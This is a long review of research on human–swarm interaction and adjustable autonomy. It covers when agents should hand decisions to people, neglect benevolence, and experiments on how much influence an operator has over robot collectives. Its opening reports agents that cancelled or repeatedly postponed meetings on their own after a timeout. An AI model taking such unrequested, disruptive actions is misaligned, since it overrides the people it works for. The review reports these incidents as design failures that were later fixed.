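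An early version of the Friday agent learned from examples when to ask its user for a decision, then waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided by itself. One agent then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because time had run out, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

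Response times vary too much for a fixed limit on waiting for a person's answer to work well. Users took five minutes on average to answer a message at their workstation, but an hour on a handheld device. If a user who hasn't yet answered is equally likely to do so at any moment, 63% of workstation answers and 8% of handheld answers arrive within a five-minute limit.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with planned sequences of steps, which they call transfer-of-control strategies. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human (H) has five minutes to decide, after which the agent (A) decides. A step D changes the team's plans to allow more time for the decision, for example by postponing the meeting. In that example, HDHA means that the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting, asks again and finally decides itself.

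To compare strategies, they calculate the expected value of each. For H(T)A, where T is the time limit, it is

∫₀ᵀ P(t)·[Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T)·[Q_A − W(T)]

where P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, S(T) is the chance that no answer has come by T, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the cost to the team of having waited until t.

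Waiting one more second adds to W but also brings a small chance of getting the better decision. If that chance is a constant ρ per second, the best moment to take the decision back is when the two balance:

W′(T) = ρ·(Q_H − Q_A)

where W′ is the rate at which the cost of waiting grows.

Suppose Collective II has settled on a site and is waiting for approval. The operator's decision is worth 6 units more than the collective's own, and the operator takes 30 seconds on average to answer, so the right-hand side is 6/30 = 0.2. If W′ starts at zero and increases by 0.01 per second, the collective should wait 20 seconds, and the operator will answer within that time in about half of cases. If the operator is busy and takes two minutes on average, the right-hand side falls to 0.05, and the collective should wait only five seconds, which gives a 4% chance of an answer. The slower the operator is,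 the sooner the collective should go ahead, and with a very busy operator it is hardly worth asking.

Scerri and colleagues show that if the loss from waiting instead grows at a steady rate and the chance of an answer stays constant, an agent that was right to hand over a decision should never take it back, however long the person has been silent. Waiting is still worthwhile because the rate of loss and the chance of an answer are the same as they were at the handover.

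Buying time doesn't help if the person is about to answer or won't answer at all. Scerri and colleagues also prove that no single strategy is best in every situation, so Electric Elves chose one for each situation with a Markov decision process, a method of planning ahead when outcomes are uncertain. The system made many thousands of decisions about when to hand over control. Users sometimes wanted a say in these decisions, so the team added constraints that could forbid an action or guarantee that a certain decision came to the user.

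Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, in *RIAACT* (2008), adapted the approach to disaster response, where seconds matter and the person may be wrong. Earlier planning methods divided time into steps. Coarse steps can miss the right moment, and very fine steps make planning too slow, so RIAACT plans in continuous time. It also adds an option to settle a disagreement between the person and the agents before anyone carries out the decision.

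In one test with six agents, the best policy left a decision with the person until 3.6 seconds before the deadline, then passed it to the agents, which were faster but made worse decisions on average. Settling a disagreement took nine seconds on average. If the agents had made the decision and the person objected, trying to settle the disagreement was worthwhile only if at least 14.8 seconds remained.

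Schurr and colleagues then simulated fires that became uncontrollable after 8.7 seconds, running each setting 50 times. RIAACT saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the person's disputed decisions, but its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to settle. A program stood in for the person, and they assumed that half of the agents' objections would be useful. The exact switching times depend on such assumptions, including that the person decides in about three seconds, whereas an operator reading four collectives on a map would need far longer.

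### When an instruction comes too early

In transfer-of-control models, delay is a disadvantage that the team accepts in return for a better decision, but with a swarm, delay can itself be an advantage. *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term neglect benevolence for cases in which an operator does better to leave the swarm alone for a while after an instruction, so that its behaviour can settle. Fan-out relies on the opposite idea, neglect tolerance, in which a robot's performance gets worse the longer nobody attends to it.

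Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, formally defined neglect benevolence, in which delaying an order to a swarm can improve the result, and proved that it exists for a class of linear systems. A one-dimensional example shows how it can arise. A swarm is moving towards a point 10 metres away and closes the remaining gap by 10% per second, so it slows down as it gets closer. As it sets off, the operator learns that it should stop at 4 metres instead. If the operator gives the order immediately, the swarm slows down for the new target and takes 37 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of it. If the operator waits, the swarm passes the 4-metre mark after about five seconds, still heading for the old target, and an order at that moment stops it there.

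Because people find it hard to judge the best moment, Nagavalli and colleagues also developed an algorithm to calculate it. A year later, in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that displays can help by showing the variables on which the robots are converging. In thesis work that Carnegie Mellon University summarises, Nagavalli changed the point on which an entire swarm agreed by altering only when some of its members updated.

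Walker and colleagues tested for the effect by having 21 people steer 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it together, so the robots had to stay close together. Each robot misread an ordered heading, often by tens of degrees, then corrected it by averaging with its neighbours. Every new order introduced new errors. Each participant did the task three times, once with no delay, once with a 10-second delay in each direction, and once with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

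| | No delay | Delay | Delay and predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Commands | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity measures how well the links between robots hold the group together. The swarm stayed better connected when the delay made people wait before giving another order. But people found fewer targets with the delay, and the predictive display only brought them back to roughly the number they had found without the delay. The experiment is therefore good evidence that waiting keeps a swarm together, but weaker evidence that it improves the mission's result.

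Operator input to a collective that is choosing a site can also come too late to be useful. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated a best-of-n swarm with two kinds of operator signal in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019). The weaker signal attracted only exploring robots. Few robots explore once recruitment is under way, so this signal had little effect except near the start. In the scenario of Cody and colleagues, the decide request is useful only between 30% support and a quorum, and the best moment within that window varies between decisions.

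### When nobody knows how good the operator is

Kaza and colleagues measured operators' accuracy in advance, but in a real mission the software may know little about the person on duty. In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024), the robots learn about the operator as they go. At each step, every robot calculates how much it would gain from the operator's help and bids that amount. The operator helps the highest bidder, and the robots use the outcome to update a shared estimate of the operator's skill.

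In one test, the operator's chance of success on some tasks is 0.1 + 0.9θ, where θ is an unknown skill between 0 and 1. If every value of θ is equally likely at the start, the expected success rate is 55%. One success raises it to 67%, and one failure lowers it to 40%. A single attempt can change every robot's bid, so it can make sense to ask for help with an unimportant task to find out how good the operator is. Each robot therefore adds a bonus to its calculation for any action that should reduce the uncertainty about θ.

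Costen and colleagues compared their bidding method with an earlier one by Dahiya and colleagues, which treats the operator's success rates as known. With four simulated robots crossing a city, the average reward was −132 for bidding and −200 for the earlier method (closer to zero is better). Bidding also did better with every number of robots from two to eight, though each robot scored worse as more of them shared the operator. The operators were simulated, and their skill did not change during a mission. Each robot had two minutes to compute its bid, nearly as long as a collective using M1 takes to make a whole decision, although bidding beat the earlier method even with less computing time.

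*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) assigns each robot failure to one of several operators, based on their past performance, their current workload and the urgency of the failure. In tests with people, this reduced the time robots spent idle and spread the work more evenly, but the comparison was only with random assignment. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot that had learned when to ask explored better and sent fewer alerts, both in simulation and with real users. The team leaves the case of several robots competing for one person to future work.

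### Collectives do not wait for an answer

The proof behind the referral index requires that the cases be independent and that each one wait for the person. Collectives meet neither condition. When search areas overlap, two collectives may be considering the same site, so the operator's judgement for one affects the other. Each choice also affects the next one, because it determines which sites will be near and which far.

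A collective also goes on deliberating while the operator is busy elsewhere. If the operator needs 40 seconds for each collective and all four start together, the fourth gets its answer after 160 seconds. Collectives using M1 took 148 seconds on average to decide and move, so the fourth answer would often come too late.

Ranking by the index alone can then put the cases in the wrong order. For example, Collective I might have an index of 2.38 and commit itself in three minutes, while Collective II has an index of 1.26 and commits itself in one. An operator who starts with I reaches II too late and saves only 2.38, whereas starting with II leaves time for both and saves 3.64.

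The software should also update its estimate while a case is open. In the simulations of M1, slow decisions were more often wrong when the best site was near and more often right when it was far. A long deliberation is therefore informative, but its meaning depends on the distance to the best site, which is unknown to the software.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) comes closer to the situation of collectives. It deals with software agents that ask a person questions and keep working while they wait. An agent may find the answer itself before the person replies, and then no longer need the person. If only the person could supply answers and the agents had nothing else to do, the best order for the questions would be by importance, following a scheduling rule from 1956. The order changes when agents can search for answers, because they have to divide their time between searching and working.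 A deliberating collective may likewise solve its own problem before the operator gets to it, but it may also settle on a bad site in the meantime.

Most of these models also treat the person's answer as the final decision. But in the site-selection scenario, an investigate request influences only ten drones, and the outcome still depends on the other 190. The value of referring a decision to the operator therefore depends partly on how much the operator's input can affect the outcome.

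## Experiments on how much influence an operator should have

The designer of a collective decides how much an operator's input can change the collective's choice. In Cody and colleagues' scenario, an investigate request turns ten of 200 drones into supporters of a site. If it turned only two, the operator could rarely rescue a difficult decision, but if it turned 150, an operator with a wrong map could send the whole collective to a bad site with one request. Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah looked for a sensible level between these extremes. They set out the problem in 2017 and tested a solution in 2019, first with simulated operators and then with 36 people, and the two tests gave opposite results.

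### The operator as a single point of failure

Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, argue that giving an operator full command creates a single point of failure, which a leaderless swarm doesn't have. The operator may have wrong information about the area or be unable to watch every part of a complicated mission. An attacker who broke into the control system would command every robot.

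They still want an operator because a person can change the goal when the wider strategy changes, pass on information that the robots' sensors can't pick up, and help when the swarm meets conditions that its designers did not plan for.

To see how well a swarm does without this help, they simulated 100 robots that followed a honeybee-inspired rule much like M1. The robots had to choose a site in ten environments with obstacles, rough ground and traps, and the team ran 30 trials in each.

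| Share of robots | Best site | Another site | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 6 | 8.8% | 70.2% | 21.1% |
| Environment 10 | 3.3% | 68.0% | 28.7% |
| The other eight | 58.0–99.5% | 0–20.5% | 0.5–39.7% |

In environments 6 and 10, an adequate site lay near the hub and the best site lay farther away, near traps and obstacles. The same environmental bias affects M1, but here there were hazards as well. The figures are shares of robots, so they are not directly comparable with success rates. Even where the swarm usually chose well, it often lost a fifth or more of its robots to traps. An operator who knew about the traps might have prevented these losses.

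Crandall and colleagues propose shared control, in which the swarm treats the operator's input as one more piece of information. They compare this to driving a single robot down a corridor, where the driver points in a direction and the robot finds its own way around obstacles. In their swarm example, the operator learns that the area around the hub will soon become dangerous, but the robots can't sense this. The operator tells the swarm to move and places a virtual beacon on the safe side to attract robots there. If the beacon is too strong, the robots search only around it and settle for a poor site nearby. If it is too weak, they may choose an excellent site that is still inside the danger area.

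Crandall and colleagues expect fault tolerance to fall as operator influence rises, and they sketch three hypothetical curves for this decline. In the best case, the swarm stays robust until the operator's influence becomes large. Fault tolerance might also fall steadily as influence grows, or collapse as soon as the operator has any influence. Which curve applies would depend on the swarm and the kind of control the operator has.

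### Four kinds of control, and the limits built into them

With parametric control, the operator changes the settings of the individual robots, such as how long they explore or how long they advertise a site at the hub. For example, if the robots keep promoting poor sites, the operator can shorten the advertising time so that they keep searching. The operator doesn't need to know where the good sites are, or to supervise the swarm closely afterwards. But people find it hard to predict how changing one setting will alter the whole group's behaviour. Eguchi et al. (2026), in *Fluidic Body*, tried to make such changes more intuitive by having 17 people use fluid-like properties to adjust how a swarm moves.

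In control by association, the operator steers a few real or virtual members of the swarm, and the others react to them. The operator has more influence when steering more members. Participants in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) had very little influence, because each steered a single robot with two keys and chose when it should share a target's location, while the rest of the swarm acted on its own. The investigate request in the site-selection scenario resembles control by association, since it also works through a few members.

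Environmental control works through virtual objects that the robots can sense. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), for instance, operators used a tablet to mark hazardous cells that the swarm did not know about. People understand this kind of control quickly, but it can take a lot of attention and helps only if the operator knows more about the area than the robots do.

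With strategic control, the operator sets goals for the mission and leaves the robots' behaviour to the swarm. The operator might choose a ready-made plan such as "find a new nest", or tell the robots to give safety more weight than size when they evaluate a site. This takes the least effort, but Crandall and colleagues consider it riskier, because robots with no model of the strategy can't correct a bad order.

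Their own interface had attractors and repellents, which they called "bug bait" and "bug bomb". To keep the operator from overpowering the swarm, they built in three limits:

- Each robot has some chance of ignoring the signal.
- The signal expires, so the operator has to keep replacing it.
- The operator must wait for a "cooldown" period before using the tool again.

Because signals expire, an absent or distracted operator can't leave robots stuck around a forgotten one. Each robot also has a chance of ignoring a signal, which protects the swarm from a mistaken or malicious operator. If each robot ignores a beacon with a probability of 20%, the chance that ten robots all obey it is only about 11%, so a few will probably continue their own search and may find something better.

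All three limits weaken good instructions as much as bad ones. The interface was also preliminary, and Crandall and colleagues left user testing for later work.

### Weak and strong beacons

Ashcraft and colleagues ran those tests with a similar honeybee swarm, which commits to a site once every robot at the hub is signalling that the swarm should leave.

This swarm also did well only in favourable conditions. With 50 robots and all sites equally far away, it chose the best of six sites in 65% of runs and the best of 48 in 39%. In another layout, poor sites stood between the hub and the good ones, and robots that found a poor site flew home to report it. This layout cut the success rate from 95% to 55%.

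The operator could place beacons on a map, and the team compared a weak and a strong version. The weak beacon affected only robots already exploring. The strong one also sent out robots waiting in the hub, and those robots ignored every site outside the beacon's circle.

In the first simulation, a program played the part of an operator who had false information. It kept placing beacons on one of four equally distant sites, whatever the robots reported. With the strong beacon, the program could make the swarm choose any of the four sites, regardless of quality. With the weak beacon, the swarm chose the best site more often, even when the program was placing beacons on another.

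The second simulation put traps around the best site. The program had information about the site but not about the traps, and kept drawing robots to the site. With the weak beacon, the swarm lost at most 21% of its robots. With the strong beacon, it lost at least 80%, which could leave too few to reach agreement.

Both simulations involved an operator who was wrong and did not learn, so the weaker beacon was bound to look better. Neither shows what a swarm loses when a well-informed operator has too little influence.

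### A module that adjusts influence automatically

Ashcraft and colleagues wanted to keep the strong beacon for useful input and limit the damage from bad input. They wrote the Influence Verification and Adjustment Module, software that tracks the robots leaving and entering the hub. When a beacon calls robots in some direction, the module lets only one to five of them go, depending on how far away the beacon is. It holds back others until robots return from that direction.

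In the trap scenario, an operator using the module would lose a few robots, and then no more would leave because none had come back. If the area is safe, robots return and the next few can set out. The operator's influence therefore depends on what happens to the robots outside the hub.

The main test used 100 robots and only the strong beacon. "High" influence meant that the operator could have eight beacons on the map at once, and "low" influence meant one. In the third condition, the operator had one beacon and the module was switched on. Because the test didn't include the weak beacon, its results don't show which beacon strength is better for people.

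The team also varied the map that the operator saw. The map was accurate, left out some sites including the best one, or showed every site in the right place but with most or all of the values wrong. The three environments were hard for the swarm but contained patterns that a person might recognise. Without an operator, the swarm chose the best site in 34% of 300 runs.

Before recruiting people, the team tested two simulated operators, with 30 runs for each combination of influence and map. The stubborn operator always placed beacons on the site the original map rated highest. The updating operator began the same way but moved its beacons if the robots reported a better site, and placed them slightly less often after about seven minutes.

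The module gave the best overall results with both programs. When the map was accurate, the stubborn program succeeded in nearly every run under all three conditions. When the map was wrong or incomplete, it succeeded in none of 60 runs with high influence, one of 60 with low influence and 18 of 60 (30%) with the module, which was close to what the swarm achieved alone. The module apparently removed most of the harmful influence and let the swarm decide for itself, as the team intended.

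### The same test with 36 people

Each of the 36 volunteers, 30 of them students, then ran three missions of up to about 16 minutes, one with each kind of map. Twelve people had high influence, twelve had low influence and twelve used the module. A mission counted as a failure if the swarm didn't reach a decision in time.

| Success rate | High influence | Low influence | Module |
|---|---|---|---|
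| Stubborn program | 33% | 34% | 52% |
| Updating program | 46% | 42% | 63% |
| People | 69% | 61% | 50% |

With people, the module went from best to worst. Overall, the volunteers chose the best site in 65 of 108 missions (60%), compared with 34% for the swarm on its own. Part of this advantage came from the maps, since the display showed the right answer in a third of the missions. When the best site was missing from the map, people succeeded 44% of the time.

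The best level of influence seemed to depend on the map:

| Successes out of 12 | Accurate map | Best site missing | Values wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Low influence | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Module | 9 | 4 | 5 |

When the map was accurate, one beacon was enough to draw robots to the right site. Operators with eight beacons did worse, and in four of their twelve missions the swarm never reached a decision. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that operators could prevent agreement by continually placing beacons, whether over many sites or just one, because the beacons kept pulling robots out of the decision process.

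When the map was unreliable, eight beacons were more useful than one. Operators with eight placed more beacons, explored more of the area and were more likely to check the displayed values. An operator with one beacon could check only one place at a time.

This pattern is almost the reverse of what the trap simulation suggested. In the simulation, a badly informed operator needed less influence, whereas the badly informed people did best with more, because they used it to find out that the map was wrong. It would still be hard to turn this pattern into a rule for setting influence, because an operator with a bad map usually doesn't know that it is bad.

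### How far to trust the numbers

Each cell in the second table has only twelve missions, so eleven successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 65% to 98%, and six successes with a rate of 25% to 75%. Strangely, people with high influence did better with a mislabelled map than with an accurate one. The accurate map may have given them less reason to watch what the robots reported, but luck could explain much of the gap.

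The quality of the map had a significant effect (p = 0.034), as did its interaction with influence (p = 0.024), but influence had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.29). The experiment gives some evidence that the best level of influence depends on the operator's information, but it doesn't establish that high influence is better than low overall, or that the module is worse than either.

The team then compared every pair of the nine cells, 36 comparisons in all, and found eight with p-values below 0.05. If there were no real differences, about two would be expected by chance. However, the team did not correct for the number of comparisons. A simple correction divides 0.05 by 36, which gives a threshold of 0.0014, and the smallest p-value, 0.011, was above it.

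The two most interesting differences were not significant. Low influence produced eleven successes to high influence's six with accurate maps, while high influence produced eleven to low influence's seven with mislabelled maps. The only significant difference between levels of influence for the same kind of map was between high influence and the module when the values were wrong, with eleven successes to five.

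Each volunteer had only one level of influence, so the high-influence group may simply have included better operators. A larger study could let every volunteer try all three levels.

### Why the simulated operators misled the designers

The programs were too persistent and kept placing beacons until the swarm agreed or time ran out. People were more restrained. Those with eight beacons placed an average of 19.5 per minute, although they could have placed up to 67, since each beacon lasted about seven seconds.

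The module's advantage over high influence came largely from limiting overuse. With eight beacons, the updating program failed to bring the swarm to a decision in 25 of 90 runs, compared with four of 90 with the module. When the swarm did decide, it chose the best site 63% of the time with eight beacons and 66% with the module. When the program had an accurate map, every failure under high or low influence was a run with no decision.

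People with a single beacon rarely had this problem. The swarm failed to decide in only one of their 36 missions without the module, but adding the module raised the number of failures to six. Sometimes the swarm split between two sites of similar quality, and the operator had too little influence to push it towards either one.

The programs also couldn't explore, because they placed beacons only on sites already on their maps. The stubborn program with eight beacons therefore never succeeded when the best site was missing from its map. People with eight beacons succeeded in eight of twelve missions, because they could send robots to parts of the map that looked empty.

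The module made the result depend more on the swarm's judgement. That helps an operator who would do worse than the swarm, such as the stubborn program, and hinders one who would do better. When the map was wrong or incomplete, people using the module succeeded in 9 of 24 missions (38%), close to the 34% the swarm achieved on its own. People with eight beacons succeeded in 19 of 24 (79%).

*Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Ashcraft, 2019), a master's thesis on the same work, proposes a middle range of influence in which a swarm can benefit from useful input without suffering much from harmful input. The results with people are compatible with this idea but suggest that the range depends on the operator's skill and information. A designer who tunes the limits with a program in place of a human operator may therefore get them wrong for people. The module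 judged an instruction by whether robots came back, which reveals a trap but is weak evidence of whether the operator is right about a site.

Ashcraft and colleagues suggest a simpler change, letting the operator make the final choice. Their volunteers seemed to spend most of each mission persuading the swarm to converge on a site. The team expects that this change would have saved much of that time and made little difference to accuracy. The decide request in the site-selection scenario partly gives the operator this final say.

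### Influence over swarms that move together

Earlier experiments had shown that affecting more robots does not necessarily help them. In 2013, Kolling and three co-workers asked 32 people to direct a simulated swarm that collected information from objects appearing around a map. In one condition, people selected groups of robots and gave them a behaviour, such as "stop" or "move randomly". In the other, they placed beacons that gave a behaviour to every robot in range.

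With 100 robots, each instruction affected an average of 30 robots with beacons and 10 with selection, but people scored 627 points with beacons and 779 with selection. Among those using beacons, scores tended to be lower when each instruction affected more robots (a correlation of −0.45). A beacon also changes the behaviour of robots that wander into its range, which the operator may not have wanted.

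A simple autonomous swarm scored 847 points, more than either group of human operators, mainly because it did so well on the open map. On maps with obstacles it scored 695, compared with 719 for operators using selection and 590 for those using beacons. Human operators therefore helped only where the surroundings were too complicated for the program, and only when they used selection, the more precise form of control. More sophisticated autonomous swarms beat people on most maps, but their designers had written them specifically for this task.

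In the 2014 paper *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, Brown, Kerman and Goodrich looked for a way to let an operator influence a swarm by steering only some of its robots. Their 100 simulated robots settle into either a flock that travels in one direction or a ring that circles in place. Each pattern is an attractor, a state to which the swarm tends to return after a small disturbance. An operator can move the swarm from one pattern to the other by steering enough of the robots, and can then leave it alone.

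A quorum rule was added to reduce the number of robots that the operator has to steer. Under this rule, an ordinary robot gives priority to steered robots only when it can see more than a set number, Q, of them nearby. With Q at zero, the operator needed to steer about as many robots in a swarm of 400 as in one of 100. Without the rule, the number rose quickly with the size of the swarm.

The value of Q also sets how easily a few robots can change the behaviour of the group. The swarm became harder to switch as the team raised Q from zero to six. A high value protects the swarm if a few robots break down or an enemy takes control of them, but it also makes the swarm less responsive to its operator. A designer can therefore adjust the trade-off between influence and fault tolerance by changing Q. However, the operator in these simulations was an idealised program, so the simulations do not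 address the difficulty that Ashcraft and colleagues later ran into.

*Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the span of an operator's influence, which is the number of robots affected, from its persistence, which is how long they stay affected. A single leader that other robots follow had too much of both, since it kept attracting followers until a ring turned into a flock. A "predator" that robots flee had too little, because they ran out of its reach and the group tended to break up. Partly steering some of the ordinary members worked better than either.

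In the same paper, 33 people tried to keep four flocks on course at once, switching between them on a screen. They could steer 70 of the 100 robots in each flock and see 20, or steer 40 and see two. On average, they kept 2.9 flocks within five degrees of the target for at least half the time in the easier condition and 1.5 in the harder one. The team changed both how many robots people could steer and how many they could see, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from having less influence.

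### Adjustable influence since 2024

More recent designs make the operator's share of control an explicit setting. Barclay and Jerath (2024), in *Human-Guided Swarms*, calculate each drone's next direction as

d′ = d + α·u

where d is the direction that the swarm's own rules would give it, u is the input from a person moving two hand-held controllers, and α is the weight of that input. If α is zero, the person has no influence. As α rises, the drones follow the controllers more closely and one another less.

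Barclay and Jerath tested operator influence, set by the parameter α, in virtual reality with 16 simulated drones and a narrow gap in a wall. The swarm could not get through by itself, but it did when a person guided it with α set to 5. The comparison used only one supervisor, and the unaided drones were flying as a cohesive group while the guided ones were circling. Barclay and Jerath say that operators could change α during a mission, but they haven't yet tested whether people would choose good values. Testing only α values of zero and five also can't show which value works best.

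The number of robots under an operator's influence may also be a poor guide to how strong that influence is. *On the role of zealots in a best-of-n problem* (2024) models a group in which stubborn members, called zealots, mix with others that copy the opinions they encounter. Both the number of zealots and how well connected they are can drive the group to the worst option. The zealots' position in the network matters when some members have many more contacts than others, but makes little difference when everyone has the same number.

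This suggests that ten supporters created by an operator could have very different effects depending on which drones they meet. But drones that receive an investigate request are not zealots, because they can still switch to supporting another option. This gives a collective some protection against a mistaken request.

Yadav, Jörg and Jain studied groups that take no instructions, such as flocks of birds near an airport, in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*. Volunteers used a virtual helper robot to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen. In one condition, they steered the helper with a joystick. In the other, they gave it commands to circle left or right, drive the flock forward or stop, and the helper worked out its own path. The volunteers performed better and reported less workload with the commands.

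The commands limit the operator differently from Ashcraft and colleagues' module, which restricted every call for robots, sensible or not. The helper follows each command in full but aims only for points outside the flock's outline, which makes it less likely to run into the group and scatter it. This guards against one well-understood mistake and leaves the operator free to decide where the flock should go. The commands also did much of the steering for the volunteers, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from restricting where the helper aims.

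## Experiments with one operator and four collectives deciding at once

Most experiments on operator influence gave the operator a single swarm to watch. With several collectives, a request helps only if it goes to the right collective before it has settled on a site. To see how well people manage this, Cody and colleagues gave 28 operators the task that their simulated collectives had already done without an operator. Cody's dissertation of April 2018 describes trials in which people supervised several collectives, so the work predates the 2020 paper.

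### Three trials per operator

Each operator completed three trials of about twenty minutes, one for each way of dividing the work. With M1, the collectives decided quickly but tended to settle for nearby sites. With M2, they corrected for distance and took longer. M3, the operator-driven baseline, shows what a person can do when the collectives supply only information and do not deliberate. Its drones searched for sites and brought back estimates of their value, but they did not recruit one another or inhibit supporters of rival sites. Support for a site grew only when drones found it themselves or the operator sent more of them.

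As in the simulations, one half of each trial started with easy decisions and the other with difficult ones, and each half began with 16 undiscovered sites. The analysis covers twelve decisions per operator with each model, for a total of 336 per model.

Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the same trials in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*. They report that the operator was also supposed to prevent two collectives from heading for the same site, which could happen because the search areas overlapped. The first to arrive occupied the site, and the other had to return to its old hub.

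Half of the operators began with M1 and half with M2, which evens out the effect of practice between them. Everyone did M3 last, so Cody and colleagues expected its results to benefit from what operators had learned in the earlier trials.

### How requests set a collective's autonomy

The interface has no control for the level of autonomy. How far a collective decides for itself depends on the requests that the operator sends it during each decision:

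| Request | What happens in the collective | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deliberation continues (M1 and M2) | – | The collective |
| Investigate | Ten uncommitted drones become supporters of a site | The site is within 500 metres | Both |
| Abandon | Supporters in the hub become uncommitted, and the collective ignores the site | At least two drones support the site | The collective, from the remaining sites |
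| Decide | Two drones commit to a site and commit others | At least 30% of the collective supports the site | The operator |

These experiments involve operator-adjusted autonomy over several decisions at once, since the operator can treat each collective differently and change course while a collective deliberates. Operators can cancel an abandon request, but a decide request is final. The collectives never ask for help, so the operator has to work out which of them needs it.

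Suppose Collective II is using M1 and has found site A, worth 1.0 and 350 metres away, and site B, worth 0.7 and 150 metres away. After two minutes, 20 drones support A, 50 support B and 130 are uncommitted. The recruitment strength of A is 1.0 × 20/200 × 0.43 = 0.043, where 0.43 adjusts for the longer trip, and that of B is 0.7 × 50/200 = 0.175. Unless the operator intervenes, the collective will probably choose B.

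Four investigate requests would bring A to 60 supporters, the 30% needed for a decide request. But A's recruitment strength would then be only 0.129, and it would need 82 supporters to match B's 0.175. An operator who sends four requests and turns to another collective may therefore come back to find that Collective II has chosen B.

To prevent this, the operator can send a decide request as soon as A reaches 60 supporters. The two committed drones then have to win over the others before B's supporters reach a quorum. The operator can instead abandon B with a single request, which counts as an intervention because a quarter of the collective already supports B. The drones that supported B may then switch to another site, so the operator might still have to build up support for A.

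Requests reach only drones in the hub, which under M1 would be about 13 of the 130 uncommitted ones. So the first investigate request could take effect almost immediately, but later ones would have to wait for more drones to return.

The same four requests would achieve more under M2, because it compensates for the longer trip. Leaving aside M2's built-in delays, 60 supporters would give A a recruitment strength of 0.30, against 0.175 for B. The operator could then move on to another collective with less risk.

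Under M3, the operator has to do all the work. Roundtree and colleagues found that operators sent an average of 5.5 investigate requests and one decide request per difficult decision. The 5.5 is close to the six investigate requests that a site with no supporters would need to reach 30%. With M2, operators sent an average of 2.1 investigate requests per difficult decision and sent a decide request in fewer than half of those decisions.

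### What the operators achieved

| | M1 alone | M1 with operator | M2 alone | M2 with operator | M3 with operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all decisions | 52.1% | 78.6% | 74.6% | 88.4% | 92.9% |
| Success rate, easy decisions | 70.5% | 95.3% | 76.7% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Success rate, difficult decisions | 6.8% | 56.3% | 64.0% | 81.4% | 88.5% |
| Mean decision time, all decisions | 2.46 min | 3.01 min | 4.79 min | 3.97 min | 5.32 min |
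| Mean decision time, easy decisions | 2.18 min | 2.10 min | 4.17 min | 3.37 min | 4.67 min |
| Mean decision time, difficult decisions | 3.20 min | 4.22 min | 5.77 min | 4.67 min | 6.24 min |
| Requests per decision per minute | – | 0.57 | – | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| Interventions per operator | – | 4.79 | – | 2.21 | 5.00 |

On easy decisions, the teams were right about 95% of the time whichever model they used, so the models differed only in speed. M1 was the best choice for these decisions because it took less than half as long as M3. On difficult decisions, M2 teams were 25 percentage points more accurate than M1 teams and took less than half a minute longer. But an operator does not know in advance which decisions will be difficult.

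Operators raised both models' success rates on both kinds of decision above what the collectives had achieved alone. They helped most with M1's difficult decisions, where success rose from 6.8% to 56.3%. Cody and colleagues describe this as more than a tenfold increase, but it is about 8.3-fold.

They also write that the teams decided faster than the collectives alone, but this is true only of M2. M1 teams took 3.01 minutes overall, against 2.46 for M1 alone. They were about as fast as M1 alone on easy decisions and a minute slower on difficult ones. The extra minute seems to have helped, because M1 teams were right more often when a difficult decision took longer (a correlation of 0.51). Operators could prolong M1's deliberation by sending drones to distant sites and abandoning nearby ones. With M2 they did the reverse, which shortened the average easy decision by 48 seconds and the average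 difficult one by 66.

If half of all decisions were difficult, an operator would raise the success rate from 39% to 76% with M1 and from 70% to 88% with M2. Assisted by the operator, each collective would make about 14 right and 5 wrong choices per hour with M1, 13 right and 2 wrong with M2, and 10 right and 1 wrong with M3. An M1 collective without an operator would make about 14 wrong choices per hour, so the operator would prevent roughly two-thirds of its mistakes.

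M1 teams still got 63 of their 144 difficult decisions wrong. (The counts of decisions here and below are calculated from the published percentages.) Operators seem to have noticed a problem, since they inspected sites about three times as often in M1's difficult decisions as in its easy ones. However, three minutes is little time to correct one collective while watching three others. People who did well on a test of mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes also tended to do better with M1's difficult decisions (correlation 0.36). Test scores were not related to success in this way under M2 or M3.

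### What "less operator influence" means

Cody and colleagues conclude that teams using M2 needed less operator influence than teams using M1, based on the number of interventions and the relationship between requests and success. However, operators sent slightly more requests with M2, at 0.66 per decision per minute against 0.57 with M1. M2's decisions also lasted longer, so the difference per decision was greater, at about 2.4 requests against 1.7.

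Operators intervened 2.21 times per trial with M2 and 4.79 times with M1, so they overruled the bias-reducing M2 collectives less than half as often. An intervention means something different with M3, because the collective makes no choice of its own to overrule.

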